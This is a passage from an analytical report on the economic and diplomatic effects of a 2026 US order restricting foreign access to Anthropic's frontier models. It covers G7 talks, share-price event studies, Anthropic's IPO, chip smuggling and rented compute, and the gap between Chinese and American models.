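The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the order was in force. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that delegates had raised a possible scheme with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The scheme would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

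If France were a trusted partner, French hospitals and start-ups could all use the models, and Washington would rely on France to keep out Chinese users. If only particular companies were trusted partners, American officials would choose which French companies got access and could remove any of them. An exemption for countries would have been closer to what allies wanted, but one for companies was easier for Washington to police.

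President Emmanuel Macron of France led the discussion with the leaders and technology executives on 17 June and had already talked through options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The Europeans mostly appealed to shared interests. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the lunch that the two sides already used each other's technology and had connected financial systems, so both would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany said the technology should be available to all countries, but that Europe also had to catch up. Diplomatic sources told Reuters that sharing innovations among trusted partners would help keep China from catching up.

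Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that the session included the head of a leading AI company from every member country and one from India, a guest at the summit. Bitter takes this as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States, even as they asked it for access.

The American companies made broader proposals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards, and that Altman called for an international forum for testing models. Canada backed the coalition, but nobody made binding commitments. Bitter reports that the leaders agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models. Macron said he expected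 progress on access within weeks.

On 26 June Washington created a group of "trusted partners" that was different from the one the diplomats had discussed. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) used the phrase for the organisations that Lutnick allowed to use Mythos 5 again, and iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reported that these were American. Lutnick lifted the order four days later, which removed the immediate need for a scheme and left allies without any agreed right to access.

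### What governments did afterwards

Much of the public reaction in June was about independence in AI. *Mythos Export Controls?*, a South Korean report (Kim, 2026), described allies as agitated and newly convinced that they needed AI of their own. There is less evidence that governments changed their spending because of the order.

Bitter cites several programmes, including the EU's InvestAI and France's PROQCIMA, as evidence that G7 members have begun to reduce their dependence. But the EU announced InvestAI in February 2025 and France started PROQCIMA in 2024, so neither can be a response to the June 2026 order. PROQCIMA is also a quantum computing programme, and a quantum computer would not replace Fable 5. The Commission's package to strengthen European chips and cloud services came out in early June, also before the order. These programmes show that Europeans were already worried about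 dependence, a worry that Trump's earlier conduct had encouraged.

Public contracts would be a better test, because a government that feared a cutoff could require its suppliers to have a fallback. The French council asked for a preference for European suppliers and judged that Europe was not yet ambitious enough about purchasing, given the stakes. There is little evidence that governments have since acted on this. That does not prove that the order had no effect, because six months is a short time for public spending to change. The EU's current long-term budget runs until the end of 2027, and ministries cannot easily leave multi-year contracts.

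Companies can move faster. Gartner analyst Mary Mesaglio advised them to design systems that can switch between models, according to Computer Weekly. This costs far less than developing a European model, and it protects a company from a dispute involving one supplier. It helps against an order covering all American suppliers only if at least one of the models comes from somewhere else.

According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Regnier said on 1 July that the Commission looked forward to intensifying talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. In the meantime, he said, it could use another American product, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

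Governments signed agreements with Washington sooner than they moved away from it. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, before Lutnick lifted the order. At the start of July, an EU delegation was in the United States to plan regular technology talks covering frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity. Regnier said that EU legislation was not up for negotiation.

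None of this guaranteed allies access. By mid-July the White House was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. For a buyer like the one in the example, the autumn hold on Britain's testers was a second, partial cutoff that was also quickly reversed.

### Did the order bring allies closer?

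The same events also support a reading more favourable to Washington. The administration took a popular American product offline within three days of its release and turned down Britain, one of its closest allies. Officials who only wanted to look tough could have chosen a measure less damaging to American interests. China could reasonably infer that the United States would give up sales and goodwill to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities, and allies could infer that Washington took seriously a danger they also faced.

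Allies then asked to be included and proposed a trusted-partner scheme. Canada backed an American-led coalition, and European governments signed up to Pax Silica while the order was still in force. Some foreign technology leaders sympathised with Washington. Uljan Sharka, head of the European AI company Domyn, told Politico that the administration had been forced to act because Anthropic had advertised how good its models were at finding software weaknesses.

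It is doubtful that the suspension showed resolve. Anthropic bore most of the harm, and a government that wanted to punish the company might have issued the same order even if it had no concern about China. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion that this was punishment by writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The administration also left comparable models from other American companies on sale on 12 June. A Chinese official could have concluded that the United States was determined to keep hacking tools out of foreign hands, or that the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. The later hold on GPT-5.6 makes the security explanation more likely, since the administration had no similar dispute with OpenAI.

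The claim about allies has better evidence. They did not leave, and the EU still joined Pax Silica after the order. But the EU had been preparing to join before 12 June, so the order does not explain its decision. The Europeans also had little choice in the short run. Farrell and Newman would expect a state with no good alternative to stay in the network and ask politely for access while it looks for one.

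A government that joins an American alliance may also be hedging against dependence on American technology. Pax Silica covers minerals and chip supplies, and its European members were still waiting for access to Mythos when they joined. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

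## What announcements do to markets

Investors can act on a suspension within minutes, while governments and large customers take months to change suppliers. Share prices therefore give the earliest estimate of how much a control costs one company or benefits another. But share prices also change every day for many other reasons, so economists need a way to isolate the effect of the announcement.

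### The event study

Economists usually do this with an event study. They take a period before the news and estimate how the share normally moves with the market, which tells them what return to expect on an ordinary day. They then subtract the expected return on the day of the news from the actual one and treat the remainder, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

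Here R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average return on days when the market does not move. If α is 0 and β is 1.5, the share should rise 3% when the market rises 2%. If it rises 5% instead, its abnormal return is 2%. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because investors may need time to understand the news.

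The abnormal return measures the effect of the news only if several conditions hold. The researcher has to know the day on which investors learned the news, and no other important news about the company can arrive at the same time. The news also can't have leaked. If investors already expect a control, they will have sold in advance, and the price will react on the day only to whatever surprises them. Finally, the abnormal return has to be large compared with the share's ordinary daily swings. A 3% move is unusual for an electricity company but routine for a young AI company.

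Licence letters make it harder to establish when investors learned of a restriction, because BIS sends the letters privately. Cadence, the chip-design software company, received its letter on 23 May 2025, but its shares fell on 28 May, when the Financial Times reported the restrictions. Shares in its rival Synopsys fell the same day, although Synopsys did not get its own letter until 29 May. A researcher who used the dates on the letters would have measured share-price changes on the wrong days.

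### Zhipu on 15 June 2026

Zhipu is a Chinese AI developer whose shares trade in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas. Many news reports treated the jump in its share price on 15 June as a reaction to the order against Anthropic.

The timing suits an event study. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic late on Friday afternoon in Washington, early Saturday morning in Hong Kong, so investors there could not trade on the news until Monday. Zhipu rose about 33% that day, after gaining as much as 48% earlier in the session (Briefs, *Zhipu Stock Jumped 33% After Washington Curbed Anthropic's Best AI*, 2026). MiniMax, another Chinese developer, rose a little over 7% (杜, *恒指、恒科齐涨！半导体、黄金板块全天爆发*, 2026).

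The Hang Seng Index rose 0.5% and the Hang Seng Tech Index rose 1.28%, according to Hong Kong Herald's *Hong Kong stocks close 0.5 pct higher*. If Zhipu normally moved one for one with the Hang Seng Index (α = 0 and β = 1), its abnormal return was 33% − 0.5%, or 32.5%.

Zhipu's true β is hard to estimate because the company had been listed only since January and had fewer than 120 trading days of history. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study of export controls, estimated each share's usual behaviour from the period between 150 and 50 trading days before the news, which in this case begins before Zhipu was listed. The uncertainty has little effect on the result because the market barely moved. Even if Zhipu normally moved three times as much as the technology index, its abnormal return would still be about 29%.

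There is also no sign that the order leaked. Zhipu rose 3.4% on Friday, before the order, according to Trading Economics' *Hong Kong Shares Rally After US-Iran Accord* (2026). The Hang Seng's closing levels imply a rise of about 1.9% that day, so Zhipu did only slightly better than the market.

Something surprised investors between Friday's close and Monday's, but the order was not the only news.

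#### Other news that weekend

Zhipu released a new model, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge* dates the launch to Saturday 13 June, while Bao's *Zhipu shares surge 33% as Wall Street boosts China AI bets* dates the announcement to Monday. On either date, investors first traded on it in the same session as the news from Washington. Anyone could build on the model for free, and it climbed to second place, behind Fable 5, on a leaderboard for front-end coding, the programming of the parts of a website that users see.

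Also on Monday, Bank of America started covering Zhipu and MiniMax with "buy" ratings and price targets of HK$1,250 for Zhipu and HK$500 for MiniMax, Bao reported. JPMorgan raised its target for Zhipu the same day, according to Briefs.

Caixin Global (2026) reported that both shares had also just fallen by about half in two weeks, as the date approached when some early investors would be free to sell. Zhipu closed on Friday at HK$1,097, down from a peak of HK$1,993 on 29 May. A 33% rise took it to about HK$1,460, still more than a quarter below the peak. Some investors may simply have thought the fall had gone too far.

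Press accounts gave different causes. Invezz (2026) credited the American restriction, while Business Recorder's *China, Hong Kong stocks gain as US-Iran framework boosts sentiment* credited Zhipu's decision to open its latest model to everyone.

#### MiniMax as a comparison

Comparing Zhipu with MiniMax roughly separates the effects of news they shared from the effects of Zhipu's own news. The order affected both companies' prospects, and Bank of America recommended both, but only Zhipu had GLM-5.2 and a higher price target from JPMorgan. The table subtracts three different measures of the market return from the stock returns, each with α = 0 and β = 1.

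| Measure of the market | Its rise on 15 June | Zhipu's abnormal return | MiniMax's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng Index | 0.5% | 32.5% | 6.5% |
| Hang Seng Tech Index | 1.28% | 31.7% | 5.7% |
| Hong Kong information technology sector | 7% | 26% | 0% |

If the order raised MiniMax's shares about as much as Zhipu's, it explains at most 6 or 7 points of Zhipu's rise, and the other 26 came from something specific to Zhipu. Bank of America's ratings do not explain the gap, because its price target was 26% above Friday's price for MiniMax but only 14% above for Zhipu.

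The last row may understate the effect of the order, since the order could have lifted other Chinese technology shares too. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose nearly 7% that day. An agreement between the United States and Iran was also raising shares across the region, so the sector's gain, like Zhipu's, can't be attributed to the order alone.

The assumption that both companies gained equally is also doubtful. Zhipu offered a good coding model the same weekend programmers around the world lost access to Fable 5. The order may have made GLM-5.2 more valuable, and GLM-5.2 may have put Zhipu in a better position than MiniMax to win Anthropic's customers. An event study of a single share cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news when the gain depended on both.

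Those customers would have been mostly outside China, because Anthropic did not offer its models there. So the gain investors hoped for had to come from foreign buyers who wanted a model Washington could not switch off. That revenue is slower and less certain than revenue from replacing a banned product at home.

A week later Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 42% in a day, although there was no new export order. Ticker attributed the rise to GLM-5.2 and the end of the company's discounts. The shares lost 11% the next day and closed at HK$2,136, compared with a listing price of HK$115 in January. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) attributed the wider rally in Chinese AI shares to Beijing's measures to expand AI use and its plans to make it easier for AI companies to list. The order probably helped Zhipu in June, but the evidence does not support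 the headline claim that it raised the share price by 33%.

### Nvidia and the design-software companies

The chip controls are cleaner cases because the companies were large, had long trading histories and usually announced the restriction separately from other news. The table shows how much each share price moved on the first trading day after the news became public. The last column subtracts the move in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which again assumes a β of 1.

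| Company and date | News | Share price | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 1 September 2022 | Licence letter on A100 and H100 | −7.7% | +0.3% | −8.0% |
| Nvidia, 16 April 2025 | Licence letter on H20 | −6.9% | −2.2% | −4.7% |
| Cadence, 28 May 2025 | Limits on design software | −10.7% | −0.6% | −10.1% |
| Synopsys, 28 May 2025 | Limits on design software | −9.6% | −0.6% | −9.0% |
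| Cadence and Synopsys, 3 July 2025 | Limits withdrawn | about +5% each | +0.8% | about +4% |
| Nvidia, 15 July 2025 | H20 sales to resume | +4.0% | −0.4% | +4.4% |

#### The 2022 letter

Nvidia was worth about $375 billion before the 2022 announcement, so an 8% abnormal fall cost shareholders about $30 billion. That was far more than the $400 million in sales the company had said were at risk that quarter, so investors must have expected the restriction to last or to spread to other products.

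They were partly right. The restriction lasted, but Nvidia said that sales of its slower chips to China largely made up for the lost business. In the quarter that ended in October 2022, Nvidia wrote off $702 million, mostly for inventory it no longer expected to sell because demand from Chinese data centres had weakened. That charge reflects the state of the Chinese market as well as the export control.

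#### The H20 letter

The April 2025 figure depends much more on β, because the whole market fell that day. The chair of the Federal Reserve had warned about the effects of tariffs, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had reported disappointing orders. Nvidia's shares usually move more than the market, and using a β of 2 instead of 1 shrinks the abnormal fall from 4.7% to 2.5%. Nvidia was worth about $2.7 trillion, so the estimated loss is between about $70 billion and $130 billion.

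Investors had some reason to be surprised. On 9 April, the day officials privately told Nvidia about the requirement, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. Investors who believed the report would have valued Nvidia's shares on the assumption that H20 sales would continue.

Nvidia's market value fell by many times more than its $4.5 billion charge or the roughly $8 billion in H20 sales it expected to lose in the following quarter. That makes sense if investors were counting several years of lost sales in China, which had brought Nvidia about $17 billion in the year to January 2025.

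### The New York Fed study

Other news on the same day can distort the market's reaction to a single announcement. To reduce this risk, Crosignani and colleagues averaged over many announcements. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List, which names buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. They then used a database of commercial relationships to find those organisations' American suppliers. This gave 250 events involving 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

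The study estimated how each supplier's shares usually moved with the market and with other common influences, such as the relative performance of small and large companies. It then added up abnormal returns from 10 trading days before each announcement to 20 days after it.

In the 10 days before an announcement, suppliers' shares fell by 0.6% on average, too little to distinguish from chance, so there was no clear sign of leaks. In the 20 days after, the average abnormal return was −2.5%, with most of the fall in the first few days. Crosignani and colleagues estimated the average loss at $857 million per supplier and multiplied this by the number of suppliers for a total of $130 billion.

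The percentage is smaller than the falls at Nvidia and Cadence, as one would expect, because adding a customer to a list removes one or a few buyers, whereas the letters covered a product's sales to all of China. The dollar total is less reliable than the percentage because a few very large companies can pull up an average measured in dollars.

#### Lost customers

The suppliers lost more business than the rules required. They stopped selling to the listed Chinese companies, as BIS intended, but they also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with other Chinese customers and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one, or that BIS would list that customer next.

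They found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers, at home or in friendly countries, over the next three years. Compared with similar companies, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, but their investment did not fall significantly.

The Chinese companies adjusted faster. Those on the lists found new suppliers inside China, and revenue rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States.

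#### Dearer loans

Banks also reacted. Crosignani and colleagues used confidential records of large loans from 38 American banks to compare 71 affected suppliers with other companies that exported to China. The banks lent the affected suppliers less in fixed-term loans, charged them higher interest and gave them less time to repay, but did not cut the credit lines that companies can draw on when needed. A control can therefore make borrowing more expensive for a company that has broken no rule and may still be profitable.

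#### How far the study applies to AI

The way Crosignani and colleagues selected cases may have enlarged their estimates of lost revenue and jobs. When BIS had listed a customer several times, they kept the case only if the first listing had produced the supplier's largest share-price fall. This removed 17 of the 156 cases, mostly ones in which the first listing affected only a minor subsidiary. They say the results were similar but less precise without this step.

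The study is a good guide to what happens when BIS blacklists an American manufacturer's customer, but a weaker one to what happens when all foreign users briefly lose access to a new product, as in the June 2026 suspension.

The losses also reach people who invest only through funds. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that American mutual funds holding the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns, and that the funds' managers responded by selling shares in companies that exported to China.

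### What share prices miss

#### Stockpiling

Buyers who expect export restrictions order early. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. BIS restricted those chips that October, before most of them were due for delivery. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips over three months in early 2025, shortly before BIS restricted that chip too.

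Fear of controls also seems to have increased Chinese purchases of chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in early 2024, as the Dutch government tightened its export rules. ASML attributed much of the rise to Chinese orders that it had not been able to fill earlier, so fear of controls was probably only part of the cause.

Stockpiling raises a supplier's sales before a control and lowers them afterwards, because customers already have what they need. Comparing the two periods therefore overstates what the control cost the supplier. Nvidia, for example, may have sold some H20s in the weeks before the April letter that it would otherwise have sold later in the year.

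Customers of a hosted model cannot stockpile it. A hospital that expects to lose Fable 5 cannot store up future answers, and even a month's warning would only give it time to find another supplier. It could, however, download and keep the weights of an open model such as GLM-5.2. A government that announces controls on hosted models in advance therefore risks less stockpiling of the models themselves, but gives customers more reason to download a substitute.

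#### Contracts and continuity plans

Customers who stay may still become more expensive to serve. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of a model's users. With such controls, a German manufacturer with engineers from a dozen countries would have to collect nationality data it previously had no reason to hold.

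Customers can also ask for terms such as a refund for days without service or the right to leave a long contract after a suspension. Suppliers usually resist such clauses, since most commercial contracts excuse a company that stops delivering because the law requires it to. If Anthropic had agreed to compensate customers, an order like the one in June could have cost it far more than its lost sales.

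These costs appear in a company's accounts gradually, as contracts come up for renewal. On the day of an announcement, investors and others outside the company can only guess at them.

### Anthropic and its share offering

An event study cannot measure the effect of the June order on Anthropic, because the company had no listed shares at the time. Investors valued it at $965 billion in a private financing in May. In June it filed for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public.

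Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out that Anthropic was trying to sell shares while the order kept one of its main products off the market. To persuade officials to lift the order, the company argued that other models could find the same software faults as Fable 5. This conflicted with its pitch to investors, who were more likely to pay a high price if they thought the model was hard to match.

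FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the order had cut the chance that Anthropic would complete its offering by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It expected the trouble to come from disclosure rather than weak demand. Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and the securities regulator's questions about this unusual risk could delay the sale until the next year.

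#### What the prospectus discloses

Anthropic's prospectus describes the June restrictions and warns that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus says such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" with customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the final outcome.

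Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning was not about the export order, but a customer worried about losing access would have the same reasons to hesitate. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that sales to government agencies make up less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so almost all the commercial risk comes from how other buyers react.

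In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that new American rules could shrink its market by stopping it from serving customers linked to China or by requiring technical limits on access (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). Lawyers write risk sections to protect against later claims by shareholders, so the warning is weak evidence of what the company expects. It does show that the company's lawyers now consider a repeat of the June order possible enough to disclose.

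#### Revenue after the order

Anthropic's annualised revenue, what it would earn in a year at its current pace, kept growing. It rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, and was $81 billion by 31 October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

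The direct loss from the order was probably small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous three months, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. At those rates, the company took in between $2 billion and $3 billion from all its products during the 18 days of the order. The lost sales must have been a fraction of that, because Fable 5 was new and customers could still use the company's other models.

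Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, after the controls ended. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to dissatisfaction with several of the company's models, concerns about data retention with Fable, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and possibly a seasonal dip. Some customers may also have chosen a second supplier because of the order, but in the accounts this would look the same as choosing a better model.

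By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, compared with about 1,500 in 2025. That increase doesn't show whether large customers left in June, because a company that spent heavily in the spring and then left would still be counted.

#### The sale in November

Anthropic sold its shares on 18 November at $83 each, above its initial target of $78, and about half of the institutions that applied received none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, passing the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at about $97 on the first day, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares that employees and others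 have the right to receive.

Investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value twice before its IPO. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the estimates fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed investors on its finances, and then to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares dropped sharply. Neither revision followed news about export controls.

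The order did not prevent a record sale. Nobody can know whether it reduced the price, because there is no way to observe what investors would have paid if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic. The sale is also consistent with the June forecast, since FutureSearch still thought an offering by the following May was likely.

### Which losses came back

Shares in the design-software companies regained about half of their first-day losses on the day after BIS withdrew its letters. They had already started to recover, because Washington and Beijing had announced a trade deal three weeks earlier and many investors expected the restrictions to end. The one-day gain therefore doesn't show that investors thought the other half of the loss was permanent.

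Cadence raised its forecast for the year in late July, but Synopsys reported disappointing results on 9 September, and its shares fell about 36% the next day. Synopsys partly blamed the export restrictions, which had disrupted new chip projects in China, but also cited problems at a large manufacturing customer and its own product decisions. The government had withdrawn the letters more than two months earlier, but a Chinese company that postponed a new chip in June did not necessarily restart it in July. Investors who bought Synopsys shares on 3 July had not anticipated this.

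Nvidia recovered much less of its business in China. In the quarter after the H20 letter, it sold about $650 million of the chips to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million, or 4%, of the $4.5 billion charge.

A recovered share price is poor evidence that a control did no lasting harm. Nvidia's shares rose from about $112 before the letter to about $164 by the time the company announced the return of the H20, because customers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than it could make. The lost sales had not returned. Similarly, after 2022, the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT hid whatever Nvidia was losing in China.

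The suppliers the New York Fed studied had no such boom, and most of their customers that had been placed on export control lists stayed there. Three years later, the suppliers still had fewer customers.

Anthropic's case was closer to Cadence's. Its models were available again within three weeks, its revenue kept rising and its share sale went ahead. But buyers no longer commonly assume, as they did before June, that an American company's commercial AI model will stay available to anyone who pays for it.

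On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Semafor reported that Zhipu was considering a multi-billion-dollar share sale after its shares had risen about 2,000% since January. If the company sold shares while the price was high, it would keep the money even if the price later fell, and could spend it on chips and researchers long after the end of the foreign suspension that helped raise the price.

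## How the instruments compare in effect and reversibility

BIS let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again after about three months, but Nvidia's business there never recovered.

An export control is effective to the extent that it denies its target a capability. How long the denial lasts and how much the control harms the country that imposes it also matter. The capability is computing power in the case of chips and, in the case of a model, whatever the target could do with that model but not with another.

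A control is easy to reverse if officials can end the legal restriction quickly, the supplier can start delivering again, and customers come back. These steps often happen at different speeds. Synopsys could serve Chinese customers again as soon as BIS withdrew its letter, but two months later it still partly blamed the restriction for poor results.

### Computing power that reached China anyway

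Chinese companies can buy foreign chips legally, smuggle them, buy Chinese chips or rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total computing power from each source in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same raw speed.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
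| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Computing power rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

That total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts China's share of the computing power sold since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' share at 72%. The two figures for China are consistent because Epoch AI counts chips by the country where they end up, and without rented computing, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million, or 9%.

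#### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and reporters say left legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second estimated sales on China's grey market by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, giving a median of 700,000.

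The count based on allegations depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's middle assumption, drawn partly from research on tax evasion, is that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling, but it allows for rates from 10% to 80%. If investigators had established that 100,000 H100e reached China, the true total would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10%, 400,000 at 25% and 125,000 at 80%.

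Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put its median estimate for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. The overlap is less reassuring than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for the grey market, and all three rely on much the same newspaper investigations.

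Customs records offer some separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large would fit large-scale smuggling.

The biggest criminal case so far involves the server maker Supermicro. The Justice Department accuses several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China.

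Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the largest disputed case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore's authorities investigated a former executive over suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence, according to Outlook India's *'Our Chips Are Being Smuggled'*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, but that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and Nvidia's general counsel had then stopped sales to it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*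 (2026). The Justice Department is investigating. The roughly 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's count could be in China, in an unlisted warehouse or in another customer's data centre. Epoch AI's simulation allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

Smuggling weakens the controls, but they still raise the price of chips for buyers who evade them. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia would not service a large cluster built from them.

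#### Rented computing

Renting probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did, and it was generally legal. ChinaTalk considers this its least certain estimate, because American cloud companies would not reveal how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 tested how much Chinese developers depend on overseas computing. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The person said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Data centres in the region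 now have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The evidence so far is a few weeks old and comes largely from anonymous sources. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was also behind schedule, but one of Reuters' sources said American developers' defences against distillation had already delayed it.

#### Chinese chips

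Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is almost as much as Chinese chipmakers had supplied in all previous years, by ChinaTalk's count, but less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia will ship in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made 2 million chips in the first year and 4 million in the second.

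Epoch AI attributes the shortfall mainly to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. US controls also keep Huawei's manufacturing partner from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

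China's domestic supply could therefore almost double in a year while its share of the world's computing power stays small. Some of the best chips have still reached China, but the controls seem to have kept Chinese companies from getting as many as American companies can.

### How far Chinese models trail

CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability

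p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI compared models by ability, which it estimated from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The gap between models can also be measured in ability scores instead of months. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

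DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably the better guide. CAISI belongs to the department that runs export controls and might prefer to find a large gap, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek conceded a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

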